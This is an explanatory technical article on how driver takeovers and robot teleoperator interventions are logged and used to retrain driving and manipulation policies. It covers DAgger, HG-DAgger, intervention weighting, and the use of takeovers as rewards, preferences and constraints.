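# Driver takeovers and robot interventions as training data

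## What a takeover is and what its record contains

Many self-driving cars and a growing number of robots run on a policy, a learned system that turns sensor input into actions. A person often stands ready to step in. When that person takes control from the policy, engineers call it a takeover or, with robots, an intervention. The vehicle or robot usually records the seconds around the event, and companies and researchers use the recordings to retrain the policy for situations its first training did not cover. How much they can learn from a recording depends on what it contains and why the person stepped in.

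### Why a policy trained on good driving goes wrong

A driving policy can output either steering and throttle commands or a path for the car to follow. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts both as end-to-end driving. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that outputs paths and runs on production cars in China. The policy takes in seven camera views and laser-scanner (LiDAR) data. Ten times a second, it generates 32 candidate paths, each covering the next six seconds, scores them and passes the best one to the vehicle's controls.

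Developers usually start such a policy off with behaviour cloning: they record expert drivers and train the policy by supervised learning to copy them. Each recorded situation *s* is paired with the action *a* that the human took, and training searches for the policy π that minimises the average of ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖². Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, write the objective in this form for self-driving city buses. For driving, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) traces the method back to Pomerleau's work on lane following. It works on robots too. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a small drone that learned to fly along forest trails from video shot by cameras mounted on a hiker, with the hiker's walking direction as the action to copy.

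Suppose every driver in the training set was good. They all kept near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain many views from there and almost none from thirty centimetres off the kerb. When the policy drives, it makes a small error and the car drifts slightly too far right. The camera view no longer quite matches anything in the training data, so the next output is a little worse and the car moves further right. A few seconds later it is heading for the kerb. Any of the drivers could have steered out of that position, but they never had to, so the training data has no examples of how to do it.

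Distribution shift is the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. A situation unlike the training data, such as the approach to the kerb, is called an out-of-distribution state. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) stresses that each error leads to a less familiar state, where another error is more likely.

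More data of the same kind may not help much. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) pushed a simulated car off course, and the behaviour-cloned policy failed to recover from the second push and hit the guardrail. The paper adds that, in the authors' experience, ten times as much training data does not fix the problem, as one would expect if the extra data also came from the middle of the lane. However, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports a cloned policy that left the lane or even the road in simulation, steered back and resumed its route, although its training set held no recovery demonstrations. The closest thing in the data was that each recording began with the car slightly misaligned, by at most 25 centimetres and three degrees. The paper presents this as a qualitative observation and claims no mechanism, so it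 is little more than a reason not to assume that a cloned policy will always fail to recover once it drifts.

Drift also explains why a policy can score well on recordings but drive badly. In open-loop evaluation, testers compare the policy's output with a recording frame by frame, and the next frame comes from the recording whatever the policy did. Each frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane, so testers see errors of a few centimetres but not the drift towards the kerb that those errors could cause. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions move the car, and the next input depends on where the car has gone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that open-loop scores cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

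Some tests are only partly closed-loop. Ren and colleagues reconstructed 596 driving scenes in 3D from takeover logs that they had kept out of training, then rendered new camera and LiDAR input from wherever the policy took the car. The policy's actions therefore affect its later input, but the surrounding traffic follows its logged paths and does not react. A driver behind who braked at a certain moment in the recording will brake at that same moment in the test, even if the car in front has stopped earlier.

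### Takeover, disengagement and correction

A disengagement is any end of automated control, whether the person or the system ended it. A takeover is a disengagement in which a person takes control while the policy is running. The correction is what the person does after taking control.

A driver sees a pedestrian step into the road, notices that the car is not slowing, and brakes. This is a takeover. It is also a disengagement, because pressing the brake pedal switches the automation off. The braking and steering that follow are the correction.

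Suppose thick fog hides the lane markings, so the system sounds an alert and hands control back to the driver. This is a disengagement, because automated control has ended, but it is not a takeover as defined above, because the driver did not initiate it. Psychologists and engineers who study drivers in simulators use the word more broadly. They also call the response to such an alert a takeover, and they call the alert a takeover request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, point out that the request gives those studies a common starting point for measuring the response, which many interventions on real roads lack because the driver acts without one.

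A third driver takes the wheel because she would rather park in a side street than in the garage ahead. The record contains a takeover and a correction, as in the pedestrian case, but the car had made no error. Such takeovers are common. A Porsche study, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), separates mandatory interventions, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones. It cites earlier recordings of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary. There was no traffic conflict, and the drivers wanted the car to behave differently.

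In the last case, a robot arm has stalled with its gripper against the edge of a bin, and an operator in another building helps it. If the operator moves the arm directly, this is an intervention, and the operator's motions are the correction. If the operator only marks a different object to grasp and the policy moves the arm, the operator has not taken control, and the log contains advice but no demonstration. California's April 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles make the same distinction. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, whereas a remote assistant supplies information, advice or revised goals and does not drive.

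Two published counts of "disengagements" may cover rather different events. California's older rules counted a deactivation as a disengagement only if it followed a detected failure or was needed for safe operation, which would leave out a driver who took over just to turn onto a side street. In the bus study, Yang, Zhou and colleagues count only switches from stable automated driving to lasting manual control. Wang and Zhou start from every logged switch-off, after filtering out signal flicker.

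### Who supervises

Most cars on sale today that can steer themselves use Level 2 systems, which control speed and steering while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The 364 drivers in Wang and Zhou's data used such systems. In these cars the supervisor is the customer, who is trying to get somewhere, has no training in judging a driving policy, and may take over out of habit or impatience as easily as out of alarm.

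Safety drivers supervise automated vehicles as their job. California's 2018 rules required these test drivers to have special training, three years of driving experience and a nearly clean record. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, a test driver monitors the surroundings, how the vehicle responds and how the automated system performs the driving task, and must be able to take over immediately. Safety drivers probably miss less than customers do, and probably also step in more often as a precaution. The fleet logs of Ren and colleagues come from a system that both ordinary drivers and safety testers supervise.

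According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told American politicians that its remote workers do not monitor vehicles to spot when they should intervene. A log with no remote intervention therefore does not show that anyone approved of the driving. California requires these workers to hold a valid driver's licence, which can be a foreign one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies in early 2026 and found that network delay between vehicle and operator varied by company, and that each company apparently set its own safe limit. None of the seven disclosed how often its remote assistants help, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this data exists.

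Robot teleoperators steer an arm with a joystick, a headset or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. In research laboratories, they are often the same people who recorded the original demonstrations. They know the task well and have little else to attend to, which makes them very different from a customer supervising a car on a motorway.

### Inside a takeover log

Whenever someone takes over from the driving policy that Ren and colleagues study, the car automatically saves a recording of the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it. The recording contains synchronised sensor data, scenario information, the model's outputs and the human's subsequent driving. The cars gathered these logs in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, account for 35.8% of the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.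 The rest involve braking, traffic signals and other matters. After discarding recordings with missing sensor data or broken paths, the researchers had 11,162 segments to train on. One of their four illustrated cases shows the car on a sharply curved ramp, in danger of hitting the kerb.

The log from the ramp contains the sensor data the policy received and the plans it produced. Each plan covers six seconds, but the policy replans ten times a second, so the car carries out only the start of each plan before a new one replaces it. Once the driver takes over, the car never carries out the rest of the last plan. The log therefore shows what the policy planned and how the driver responded, but not whether the car would have hit the kerb or narrowly made the turn.

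The moment of takeover is hard to pinpoint. Wang and Zhou describe ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 clips that each cover the ten seconds before and after a logged disengagement. Each clip consists of a front video, a file of identifiers and timestamps, and 13 tables of signals sampled up to 100 times a second, including pedal and steering inputs, the acceleration the automation commanded, and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system registered as disengaged. The median gap is only 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how each make of car handles driver input. But a driver who cancels with a button leaves no pedal or steering trace, and pressing the accelerator overrides some systems without switching them off. Separating the policy's behaviour cleanly from the human's therefore requires both the first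 driver input and the change of status.

Even a detailed log can omit information the driving system used. About two-thirds of the ADAS-TO clips come from manufacturers' own assistance systems, and the recorder could not read which vehicle those systems had chosen to follow. The researchers reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. The log does not show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the controller was at fault.

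The human's actions begin when the situation is already dangerous. Wang and Zhou measure the danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 2,031 takeovers the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of those the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was shorter than the lowest in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Yang, Zhou and colleagues are careful to keep the frames from before the takeover, reasoning that emergency manoeuvres may contaminate the later ones.

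None of these logs records why the person acted. Wang and Zhou had people review the clips' video and signals to exclude planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 of the 16,446 takeovers.

### A place, a verdict and an example

A log might show where the policy is weak, record a judgment of what the policy did, or give an example of what to do instead. People often use "learning from takeovers" to mean all three, but a given log may contain only one.

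The place asks least of the log. Yang, Zhou and colleagues observe that disengagements of their buses cluster at particular points on the route, such as unprotected turns and busy merges. An engineer who knows this can collect more recordings there, or rebuild the spot in simulation, without trusting anything the safety driver did. The fog case yields a place too, although no one took over. (Companies also look for weak places with shadow mode, in which a model runs on live sensor data without controlling the vehicle.)

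A takeover is a verdict that the policy behaved badly only if the driver was reacting to that behaviour, which is true of the pedestrian case but not the side street. Even then, the takeover shows only that something in the preceding seconds was unacceptable, not which second it was. California's DMV had a similar problem with its disengagement reports, which it dropped in 2026 because they mixed routine and precautionary deactivations with real failures and, in its words, "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had pressed for the change, so the motive calls for some caution, but the argument is sound and applies equally to a training set that marks every takeover as a fault of the policy.

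The example is the most valuable of these and the easiest to misread. It comes from a state that the policy's own errors led to, and the original recordings lacked such states. But the human must have acted well, and the action must fit the moment that training pairs it with. If the driver on the ramp turns the wheel when the tyre is twenty centimetres from the kerb, the log contains a good example of getting away from a kerb, but not of taking the curve properly, because it was already too late for that.

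## The correction as a demonstration

A driver who steers away from the kerb adds an example to the log that careful driving would never have supplied. The simplest way to use it is to add it to the training set like any other recording. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) gave the mathematical case for collecting such examples by showing that expert actions recorded in states the policy itself reaches can prevent the compounding errors that may occur under behaviour cloning. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is still the reference point for work on takeovers, although a person at a steering wheel cannot easily do what it requires of the expert.

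### What one mistake can cost

Let a policy π run for *T* steps, and let each step carry a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 while the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. *J*(π) is the expected total cost of the run, and *J*(π\*) is the same figure for the expert. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, which is roughly what a test on held-out recordings measures. Ross and colleagues then give the bound

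*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* comes from the chance of a mistake and the other from its consequences. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in states the expert visits, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most *T*ε. After that, it may be in states it wasn't trained on, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. In some problems the extra cost does grow this fast, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

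Now train the policy on expert actions in the states it reaches itself, and let ε be its rate of disagreement there. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound becomes

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε.

The policy still makes about *T*ε mistakes in a run. But ε now also covers the states after a mistake, so the policy usually does what the expert would do there, and each mistake adds at most *u*.

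A run of 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. If ε = 0.0001, the policy makes a mistake in about one run in ten. Under behaviour cloning, that mistake could spoil up to 1,000 steps, so the average extra cost could be as high as 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If the policy instead trains on expert actions from its own states, and *u* = 5, the average extra cost is at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The comparison slightly overstates the second method's advantage, because the two values of ε measure different things. A policy will probably disagree with the expert more often in the unusual positions its own errors produce than in the middle of the lane. But in this example, the error rate in those positions would have to rise to 0.02, or 200 times the original figure, before the second bound also reached 100.

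### DAgger step by step

The algorithm alternates between running the policy and retraining it:

1. The expert performs the task. The recorded states and actions form a dataset, and behaviour cloning on it produces the first policy.
2. The policy runs and visits states of its own, including those its errors lead to.
3. For every state visited, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
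4. The new pairs join the dataset, which keeps all the earlier ones.
5. Behaviour cloning on the whole dataset produces the next policy, and the cycle returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the developers keep whichever policy does best in validation. Because early policies are poor, the expert may share the driving. At each step, the car carries out the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise. β starts at 1, then either drops to zero at once or shrinks by a fixed factor each round. The label is always the expert's action, whichever action the car carried out.

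In the kerb example, the first policy drifts right, and the expert labels the views near the kerb with "steer left". The second policy steers away from the kerb but may overshoot towards the centre line, so the expert labels those views too. Over the rounds, the dataset fills with the situations that the policy's particular weaknesses tend to lead it into.

The proof treats each round as one turn in a repeated prediction game. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Ross and colleagues conclude that at least one policy in the sequence satisfies the *uT*ε bound, plus a constant that does not grow with *T*, where ε is the average loss of the best available policy over the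 states visited in all rounds. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to *uT*, which is 5,000 in the worked example. The training loss of a deep network is also not convex in its weights. For modern policies, the theorem therefore supports the method but does not guarantee any particular result.

The original experiments needed far fewer rounds. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a simple linear controller learned from a human's steering on a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off at any point. More laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of new data, the controller had stopped falling off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had always jumped from some distance away and no example showed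 how to get clear from close up. DAgger collected those examples, and its controller travelled much further.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The expert's label has to be right. In *Super Mario Bros.* the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact outcome of every action, so its labels were close to optimal. Driving experts are less dependable, even in simulation. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, let a driving policy run in the CARLA simulator until it collided, then asked PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's internal data, what it would have done in the moments before. They projected each of the expert's plans forward and found that about 30% would still have led towards a collision. PDM-Lite follows a precomputed route and mostly responds to danger by braking, which does not help when the car is too close to stop and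 has to swerve. The projection assumes that other road users carry on as they were, so the 30% is an estimate. Still, this is an expert with near-perfect scores on a standard benchmark, and a policy that copied those labels faithfully would have learned to crash while braking. (People's corrections are often suboptimal too, for reasons of their own.)

Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps, *u* is a small constant. If one error can ruin the rest of the run, *u* may be as large as *T*, which makes *uT*ε no better than *T*²ε. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes environments with hard branches between good and bad outcomes, where even the best actions are useless after the wrong branch. A car on an icy bend may have taken the wrong branch a second before anyone notices. Zhong and colleagues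 account for this in their data collection by estimating a point of no return, after which no available plan prevents the crash. In one of their two collection runs, the expert takes over near that point, when ordinary emergency braking would no longer prevent the crash but changing path and speed still could.

The policy must also be able to fit the labels. The ε in DAgger's bound is the loss of the best policy in the class the developers are training, and if that policy is poor, collecting more labels will not help. Large networks can fit far more than the linear controllers of 2010, but they cannot fit a label that depends on information missing from their input. If the expert brakes for a cyclist hidden from the car's cameras, the training set may contain two nearly identical views, one labelled "brake" and the other "continue". The policy can then only pick one arbitrarily or output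 something in between. Zhong and colleagues found such cases among PDM-Lite's labels and restricted the expert's view to match the policy's. Developers cannot restrict a human driver in the same way, because the driver hears sirens, feels the road surface and remembers the cyclist from ten seconds ago.

### When ordinary demonstrations are enough

The *T*² in the behaviour cloning bound is a worst case, and behaviour cloning often works well. Spencer and colleagues explain why by asking whether the policy class can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the expert's recordings cover the states the policy will visit. They use the answers to derive three regimes of covariate shift (distribution shift in a policy's inputs).

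In the easy regime, the policy class can represent the expert exactly. Enough data then drives ε towards zero, the policy stays on the expert's path, and nobody needs to collect corrections. The paper reports that the standard simulated benchmarks for imitation learning fall in this regime. With 25 expert runs to copy, plain behaviour cloning scored 4,605 on the running task HalfCheetah, against the expert's 4,487, and 5,349 on the walking task Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496. The largest shortfall was on the four-legged robot Ant, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186, with a wide spread between runs. Doing well on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a method prevents compounding errors, because the benchmarks produce few of them.

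In the hard regime, the policy cannot match the expert exactly, and it also reaches states that the expert never visits, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from them. In the worst case, only repeated access to the expert reduces the growth in cost from *T*² to *T*, and the argument for DAgger applies in full.

The authors call the regime between these two the Goldilocks regime. The policy is imperfect, but the expert's recordings contain every state it will reach, even if some appear only rarely. Let *C* be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert does. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of *TCu*ε and *T*²ε. If the policy in the worked example visits no state more than ten times as often as the expert, the bound is 5 instead of 100. At *C* = 200 it is 100 again. The authors propose running the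 policy in a simulator to find which states it visits, then giving more weight to the existing demonstrations of those states. In theory, the extra cost then grows only linearly in *T*, and the expert doesn't have to provide more demonstrations. They could not show the gain on the standard benchmarks because behaviour cloning had left almost nothing to improve.

Spencer and colleagues, several of whom worked at the self-driving company Aurora Innovation, speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in practice. In driving, whether it holds probably depends on the situation. Human drivers wander a little within their lane, so recordings may well cover small drifts. The training data of the cloned CARLA policy that got back to the road had at least included slightly misaligned starts. Recordings are less likely to cover near-collisions. Zhong and colleagues compared the training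 data of SimLingo, a camera-based driving policy, with its driving in simulation. SimLingo came within a second or two of a collision far more often than the expert in the data had, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. When the expert almost never gets into such a state, *C* is very large, and the recordings are of little use for learning how to get out of it.

### Letting the human decide when to take over

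DAgger also assumes that the expert can label any state on demand. A planning program can do this, but people find it hard. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm controlled 20 times a second. A 30-second task produces 600 states per attempt, and for each one a person would have to estimate the right movement and rotation of the gripper in three dimensions.

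Labelling live, with a steering wheel, is quicker but has a different problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people control a vehicle by feedback. They turn the wheel a little, see how the car responds and adjust. If the policy does all the driving while the human only supplies labels, the wheel has no effect and the human loses that feedback. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car carry straight on will probably turn it further, so the log will record a sharper turn than the driver would make if the car responded. Switching control between human and policy at random is hardly better, because the car responds to the wheel only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. Pilots can overcorrect a slow-responding aircraft until it oscillates, and Kelly and colleagues expect something similar here. In their simulated driving test,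 DAgger became less stable in later rounds, as the human's share of control shrank. They suspect that the labels had got worse, though they did not measure this directly.

HG-DAgger, where HG stands for human-gated, lets the person decide when control changes hands. The policy drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The human then takes over, brings the car back to safety with uninterrupted control, and returns it to the policy. If *g* is 1 while the human is in control and 0 otherwise, the combined system acts as

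π(*x*) = *g*(*x*) π_H(*x*) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) π_N(*o*),

where π_H is the human, π_N the learned policy ("novice"), *x* the full situation and *o* the part of it that the policy can observe. Only the moments with *g* = 1 enter the training set. The rest of the loop is DAgger's: add the new pairs to the old ones, retrain and run again. This is the takeover of a production car in the form of an algorithm.

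The change gives up the full labelling that DAgger's guarantee depends on. The *uT*ε bound requires a low error rate across all the states the policy visits, so the expert has to label all of them. HG-DAgger collects labels only after a takeover. The first few come from a state the policy reached, but the later ones come from states the human reached while recovering. The moments when the policy was going wrong get no label, nor do the long stretches when the human saw nothing to object to. A driver who reacts slowly, or has become used to a recurring fault in the policy, leaves gaps that the algorithm cannot detect. Kelly and colleagues do not prove a bound, and they warn that the method does not suit tasks in which the human cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

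They tested it on a two-lane road where the policy had to weave between stationary cars spaced roughly every 30 metres. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The test used a real car, but the obstacles existed only in software. A safety driver sat in the car while a second person with a separate wheel and pedals acted as the expert. Over the first 5,000 recorded samples, the behaviour-cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. They caution that so little driving has limited statistical significance. The simulated results are somewhat better evidence, and there HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two.

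The researchers also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's "doubt". The policy consisted of several networks, and doubt measured how much the networks' outputs differed. The researchers recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get the threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 0.6 times per kilometre when it started with doubt below the threshold and 7.5 times when it started with doubt above it. So the moments people chose to take over carried information about where this policy was likely to fail.

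### How much a correction should count

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did by itself. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy retrained only on human actions may behave quite differently from its predecessor and make new mistakes in new situations, where nobody has corrected it. To keep the new policy close to the old one, they leave the policy's own actions in the training set but give the interventions more weight.

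Their reasoning is based on what they call bottlenecks, the parts of a task that require a precise sequence of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to intervene when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. The timing of the intervention therefore shows where the bottleneck is, and the correction demonstrates how to get through it.

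The method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), stores the human's samples and the policy's samples separately and draws equal numbers from each during training. The policy π minimises

‖π(*s*_I) − *a*_I‖² + ‖π(*s*_R) − *a*_R‖²,

where I marks samples from interventions and R those from the robot's own control. If a log contains 9,000 policy samples and 1,000 intervention samples, each intervention sample counts nine times as much as a policy sample. The developers have no weight to tune, because the ratio follows from the data.

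Operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. (Covid restrictions kept the researchers from their real robots.) One task was to pick up a rod and thread it through a ring, the other to insert a coffee pod and close the lid. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations, then added three rounds of interventions, each about a third the size of the initial dataset. For comparison, the same operators recorded an equal amount of additional ordinary demonstrations. The final success rates were:

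| Training data | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| With more full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| With interventions, policy samples discarded (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| With interventions and policy samples, unweighted | 74.7% | not reported |
| With interventions and policy samples, balanced (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

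On the threading task, interventions were no better than the same amount of ordinary demonstration until the researchers weighted them. This fits poorly with the simple version of DAgger's argument, in which data from the policy's own states should be worth more however one trains on it. The training method made most of the difference. When the researchers applied IWR to the data collected with HG-DAgger, it reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee, almost the same as on data collected with IWR. The absolute figures are probably too high, since each counts the best of several saved versions of a policy, but that applies to every row.

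The experiment also tested whether collection has to happen in rounds. One operator gathered three rounds' worth of interventions in a single session with the first policy. Performance did not differ significantly on threading and was about 7% lower on the coffee task. The authors attribute the drop to the coffee task's greater length, which allows more kinds of failure than a single policy runs into. For a short task, a single large batch of corrections may be enough.

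The policy samples that IWR keeps include the seconds before each takeover, so the robot still trains on the behaviour that made someone intervene. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a system called Sirius, which sorts the samples into four classes: the original demonstrations, the robot's autonomous actions, human interventions, and the robot's actions just before an intervention. Training maximises the average of *w* log π(*a*|*s*), where the weight *w* depends on the class. Interventions get a high weight because they take a lot of effort to collect and come from the difficult parts of the task. The actions just before an intervention get a low weight because the human evidently thought the robot was about to fail. The autonomous actions that nobody interrupted stay in as ordinary, acceptable behaviour.

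Sirius is meant for robots that are already in use. A person supervises the robot as it works, while the system trains the next policy from the logs. Because the person rescues every attempt that is going badly, nearly all the recorded attempts succeed, so it is hard to tell from the outcomes which actions were good. This hampers offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored data and usually weights actions by a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state. The moments when the person intervened are still informative, so Sirius bases its weights on those.

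Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with offline reinforcement learning methods and IWR on two simulated and two real tasks that required precise contact with objects. They report that its success rate was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than that of the best earlier methods. Storage is a concern for a system that runs for months, and they found that a well-chosen 15% of the data gave results as good as the full log, or better. A large log consists mostly of routine successes, which can outweigh the few minutes that are most useful for training.

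### What recent methods kept

Work since then has mostly kept the same loop (run the policy, let someone correct it, add the corrections, retrain) and, where people do the correcting, has mostly let them decide when to step in. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), from the team behind Sirius, extended the loop to many tasks at once and added learned monitors that predict failures and call for help. *ARMADA* (2025) used Sirius as a baseline. Over three rounds, the share of robot operation that needed a human fell by 8.8 percentage points with Sirius and 23.3 with ARMADA. Part of that gap may come from the starting point, since ARMADA needed more human help than Sirius in the first round.

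Zhong and colleagues still used takeovers even though their expert is a program that could label every state. They collect the expert's demonstrations mainly from around takeovers, and improve the labels by generating alternative paths and speeds and keeping those projected to avoid a collision. Retraining SimLingo this way raised its success rate by 6.2 percentage points on one simulated benchmark and from 55% to 66% on another, built from unfamiliar situations. Improving the labels was therefore worthwhile, at least where a simulator can check each plan.

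*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections mainly to teach a two-armed mobile robot how hard to press, rather than to counter drift. The robot learns from recordings of people wearing matching grippers on their hands. These recordings show how the hands moved but not how hard they pressed, and a robot that copies only the movement will touch a surface without pushing on it. Corrections made on the robot itself supply the missing commands. Two rounds of corrections raised average task progress by 72.95 percentage points on two long tasks with a lot of contact, far more than one would expect if the corrections had only extended the range of positions covered.

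HG-DAgger is still the standard comparison, and the main complaint against it now is that its labels come late. A person who waits for a visible error will always begin by undoing it, so the policy gets many examples of backing off and trying again. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, found that robots trained on such data make these recovery motions even when nothing has gone wrong. Their operators wear a headset that shows the gripper's planned path for the next second and a half, and can take over before the error occurs. In four real tasks, with only five correction episodes per condition, a policy trained from scratch had an average success rate of 70.3%, against 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model that had already learned from images and text, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%.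 The method also changes the training objective, so those gains can't all be attributed to the earlier timing. In a separate comparison of the data alone, the early corrections reduced needless recovery motions about tenfold.

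## The takeover as a verdict on the policy

A driver who brakes far too late and far too hard has given a poor demonstration, but she was still right that the car should not have carried on. Her decision to take control is informative however well she drives afterwards. Leaving the policy alone is also informative, because a supervisor who doesn't touch the wheel for ten minutes has mildly approved of ten minutes of driving. Mandlekar and colleagues treated the intervention signal as an implicit reward, but used it only to weight examples for imitation. Other methods train the policy more directly on the person's verdict.

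### One takeover, used three ways

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a van that has stopped in its lane. For simplicity, suppose the policy makes one decision a second and can only hold the car's speed, slow gently or brake hard. It holds the speed at 45 metres from the van and again at 30 metres. At 15 metres the driver takes over and brakes hard. From 45 metres, the car could have stopped just short of the van by slowing at 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking. From 15 metres it needs 7.5 m/s², an emergency stop.

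A policy trained on this log as a demonstration learns to brake hard at 15 metres. The log contains no example of slowing down at 45 metres, where the car should have started braking. The retrained policy may therefore still approach the van at full speed and then make an emergency stop.

Developers can instead turn the takeover into a reward. They give −1 to the policy's last action before the takeover, which was holding speed at 30 metres, and 0 to everything else. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, then spreads the penalty backwards through a value function. If each step of delay reduces a penalty by a tenth, holding speed one step earlier, at 45 metres, is worth −0.9, as long as the policy would also hold speed at 30 metres. Training therefore discourages holding speed well before the point where the driver acted. But the −1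 doesn't indicate which action would be better. The policy has to learn that slowing gently avoids a takeover, either by trying it or from stored examples.

The third option is preference learning, which here uses the judgement that at 15 metres braking hard is better than holding speed. If *a*⁺ is the preferred action and *a*⁻ the rejected one, a common loss is

−log σ(β log π(*a*⁺|*s*) − β log π(*a*⁻|*s*)),

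where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the policy makes *a*⁺ more likely relative to *a*⁻. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which developers first used to train language models on pairs of answers, works in much the same way but measures both probabilities against those of a frozen reference model.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A policy that brakes hard with probability 0.8 and holds its speed with probability 0.1 has the same loss as one that brakes hard with probability 0.08, holds its speed with probability 0.01 and slows gently the rest of the time, even though slowing gently at 15 metres means hitting the van. A preference pair moves the policy away from one error but doesn't discourage others, so developers often combine it with imitation.

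### Approval and disapproval as constraints

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) starts from a simple model of the supervisor, in which the person considers some combinations of situation and action good enough. The person leaves the robot alone while it stays within this set, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

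Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), trains a function *Q*(*s*, *a*) that estimates the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Each takeover divides the log into parts, and each part restricts *Q*:

- In the early part of the policy's run, which the person left alone, each action must cost no more than a threshold *B*: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*.
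- In the last part before the takeover, each action must cost more than that: *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B*.
- During the correction, the person's action must cost less than any alternative *a*′ in the same situation: *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′).

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. For example, an action the person accepted adds max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*) to the loss. The total loss is ℓ_B + λℓ_C, where ℓ_B covers the two threshold rules, ℓ_C covers the corrections, and λ sets their relative weight. The value of *B* doesn't matter and is set to zero in the paper.

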